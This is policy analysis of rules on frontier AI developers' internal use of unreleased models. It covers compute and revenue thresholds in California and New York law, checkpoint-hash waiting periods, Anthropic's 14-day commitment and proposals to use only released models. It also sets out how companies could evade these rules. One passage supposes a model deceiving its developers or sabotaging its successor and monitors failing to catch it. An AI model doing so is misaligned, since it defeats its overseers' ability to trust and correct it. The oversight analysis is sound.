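Developers could still avoid the rule through its definitions. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a large run, but a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. A checkpoint saved at 6 × 10²⁵ operations is arguably not a frontier model yet, so staff could use it before the internal-use duties applied to it. A developer could also train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. If the smaller model's own training stayed below the threshold, it might fall outside the definition even if it were nearly as capable, because the law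 does not clearly count the computing used to produce those outputs.

The revenue test makes the law partly depend on release after all, since companies earn revenue mostly by releasing products. Suppose a start-up raises $10 billion from investors, trains a model with 10²⁷ operations and uses it only to build the next one. Without customers it has almost no revenue, so it isn't a large frontier developer and has none of the four duties on unreleased models, though it would still have to report critical incidents.

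California may revise these tests. Its Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards, taking into account whether the definitions are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". Neither Article 2(8) of the AI Act nor Article 3(3) of the convention comes with a similar instruction.

Once the state knows that a company is covered, it has the much harder task of judging whether the company really assessed and managed its risks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about safety that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. An official can check that a risk summary arrived on time, but experts may disagree about whether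 it is right.

### A waiting period before internal use

A rule about dates would give officials something more definite to check. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, proposes that developers file each checkpoint's hash, which identifies the exact file, with an auditor. Developers could then use the checkpoint only for safety testing for a fixed number of days. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those involving long tasks or large groups of agents, take longer to appear.

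Suppose the wait is 30 days. A developer files the hash of checkpoint A on 1 June, keeps training, and files the hash of checkpoint B on 11 June. Its staff may start using A on 1 July and B on 11 July. If the serving records show that staff used A to fix a bug in a commercial product on 20 June, the developer has broken the rule. The authority doesn't have to decide whether anyone supplied the model, whether the activity was commercial, or whether the process was essential to a product.

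Enforcing such a rule would require verifying that the developer registered the checkpoint, when ordinary use began, and that all earlier use was testing. The last still means showing that something did not happen, but only over a few weeks on the developer's own systems, instead of across every route to every possible recipient. Random sampling is also much more likely to find a violation. A company that breaks the waiting rule to gain a real advantage will probably use the model thousands of times, and each use would be a logged request, while a release to one partner may appear in a single line of an access list.

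The rule would apply to a family of models once any checkpoint was "substantially more capable" than the last model to complete its wait, and it would exempt models below a minimum level of ability. Capability is harder to verify than computing power, because a developer could test its model half-heartedly and report a low score. The proposal includes a penalty for wrongly claiming that a model is not covered. It also makes gradual evasion difficult, because each checkpoint is compared with the last model that completed its wait. If five points on some index counted as substantial, a developer that improved its models by two points at a time would trigger the rule at the third step.

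Developers could continue training a checkpoint during the wait. The post considers banning that too, but rejects the idea because developers would save fewer checkpoints for testing, and research ideas would pile up during the pause and produce a larger jump afterwards. In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, subject to later review by a public body.

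Anthropic's chief executive has proposed a similar wait with a different scope. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes a speed limit among five principles for federal legislation. Developers would have to wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the company's commitment not to apply a new model to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" for 14 days after training it.

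Häggström objects that 14 days is far too short. The wording is just as much of a problem for an inspector, because it bans using the model for capabilities research but allows every other use. An engineer might ask a new model to speed up the software that runs both customers' chatbots and training jobs. Whether that counts as capabilities research depends on the engineer's purpose, so the rule has the same weakness as the AI Act's "sole purpose" test. The start date is also uncertain, since developers often keep training a model after staff begin to use it, though filing a hash of the model would at least establish the date.

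A 14-day wait also gives an outsider almost no time to act. METR's review of one part of an Anthropic risk report took more than seven weeks. A regulator could still use the logs to punish a breach afterwards, but it could rarely stop one.

### Using only released models for AI research

In *If it's not safe for the public*, a LessWrong post of 24 November 2026, Brinton proposes that AI companies be allowed to use only publicly released models in their own research and development. This would remove the gap between internal and public models instead of timing it. From a METR chart of Anthropic's models, Brinton calculates that the internal models were on average about 5 points ahead on a capability index called AECI between late February and late September 2026. The proposal's main aims are to let the public see what AI can do and to reduce the pressure to race. Brinton thinks companies could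 accept the rule because it would not badly damage their revenue or end the United States' lead over China.

Under the AI Act, a company benefits if its model is unreleased, which it cannot fully prove. Brinton's rule would instead benefit a company whose model is released, which the company can prove with a web page and a working account. If a company subject to both laws told the European Commission that a model was unreleased, it would be admitting that its engineers must not use the model for AI research.

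The authority would still have to check that researchers were not secretly using another model, again by examining access lists and serving records. It would also need to compare the released model with the internal one, because a company might offer the public a weakened version, or a version at a price nobody would pay, and claim to have met the condition. Laws could define release by price, number of users and capability, but each definition would bring new disputes. They would also have to define "AI research", because the same model may help to write both accounting software and software for training AI models.

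Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, combines the two ideas by proposing that no model be allowed to help build its successor until it has been publicly available for at least 90 days. Patel would accept a public version with extra safeguards, even one that refused to do advanced AI research. For example, Anthropic could use Mythos internally if the public had access to Fable, a more heavily safeguarded version of the same model. This allowance makes the rule more practical, but the authority would have to confirm that the public and internal versions were the same underlying model.

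Some people at AI companies think their best models are too dangerous to release. Patel answers that such a model is even more dangerous when it builds the next generation of AI, and that if a company's monitors can't catch a user making a bioweapon, the company can't trust them to catch a model sabotaging its successor. This argument is persuasive about models that might deceive their developers, but less so about misuse. Some of the millions of people who could use a public model want a weapon, while a company can choose which employees have access, so a model could be safe enough for a small research team before it is safe enough for everyone.

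| Rule | What the authority verifies | Easier than proving non-release? | What remains hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's and New York's laws | Training computation, revenue, and whether the developer filed its reports | Yes | Judging whether the risk assessments are any good |
| Wait after filing a hash | Registration, and the date of first ordinary use | Mostly | Telling testing from use; finding unregistered checkpoints |
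| Anthropic's 14-day commitment | Date of training, and purpose of use | Not by much | Establishing why staff used the model |
| Released models only | That each model used for AI research is public | Partly | Finding secret use; defining release and AI research |

### Objections

The state laws burden few researchers. Hardly any university could pay for a run of 10²⁶ operations, and the main duties also apply only to developers with $500 million in revenue. A waiting period would burden a developer more. Under the hash rule, staff could not use a new checkpoint even for safety research, unless it counted as testing, and a small correction to the weights would produce a new file and restart the wait. Amodei's narrower version avoids much of this by not restricting other uses, but it is harder to check, as narrow prohibitions generally are. Legislators would have to decide how much useful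 work they were willing to delay for easier enforcement.

Supporters intend the rule to cause some delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that Anthropic's 14-day wait would postpone it by about two weeks if the company continued the policy throughout. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and the longer estimate assumes the rule would apply to every small improvement from January 2027. Lifland would like a longer wait. Amodei considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

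Developers also worry about disclosing unreleased work. California exempts the summaries on internal use from public records requests and lets only officials with a specific need read them. Developers can redact trade secrets from published documents, but must describe what they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Filing hashes would reveal even less, mainly how many checkpoints a company has and when it saved them. Brinton and Patel would reject the premise that unreleased work should stay secret, because they want the public to know what companies have built.

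Relabelling is a more serious threat to the waiting rule. A company could give a new model to 1,000 engineers, ask them to do their normal work and describe the result as a safety test. Banning tests that look like normal work would make testing worse, because realistic tests sometimes do. The law could instead restrict what happens to the model's output. During the wait, it might require testers to use named accounts on an isolated network, and require the company to keep the output out of its products and training software. An inspector could then pick recent changes to the company's code and ask which model wrote them. This would not catch an engineer who retyped the model's answer, but it would make company-wide use hard to disguise.

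Location is a problem for every rule. New York's law applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, so a company that trained a model in Texas and used it only there could stay outside it. California's law, Senate Bill 53, does not specify where the developer or its users must be, and many of the largest developers have their headquarters in the state. If an American company avoided the AI Act by switching off access for its Dublin office, that would not exempt it from California's law. But California would struggle to enforce a penalty against a developer with no staff or assets in the United States.

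States can reduce the gaps between them by cooperating. Narayan proposes that New York share confidential safety reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. A federal law could cover the whole country, but it might also displace state laws. Senate Bill 53 expressly gives way to federal law that preempts it. Amodei, quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), writes that a federal bill should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. Even a strict federal law would not apply to a laboratory in China, and Lifland argues that this makes an international agreement necessary. Each member country would need a way to check what developers in the others were doing with unreleased models.
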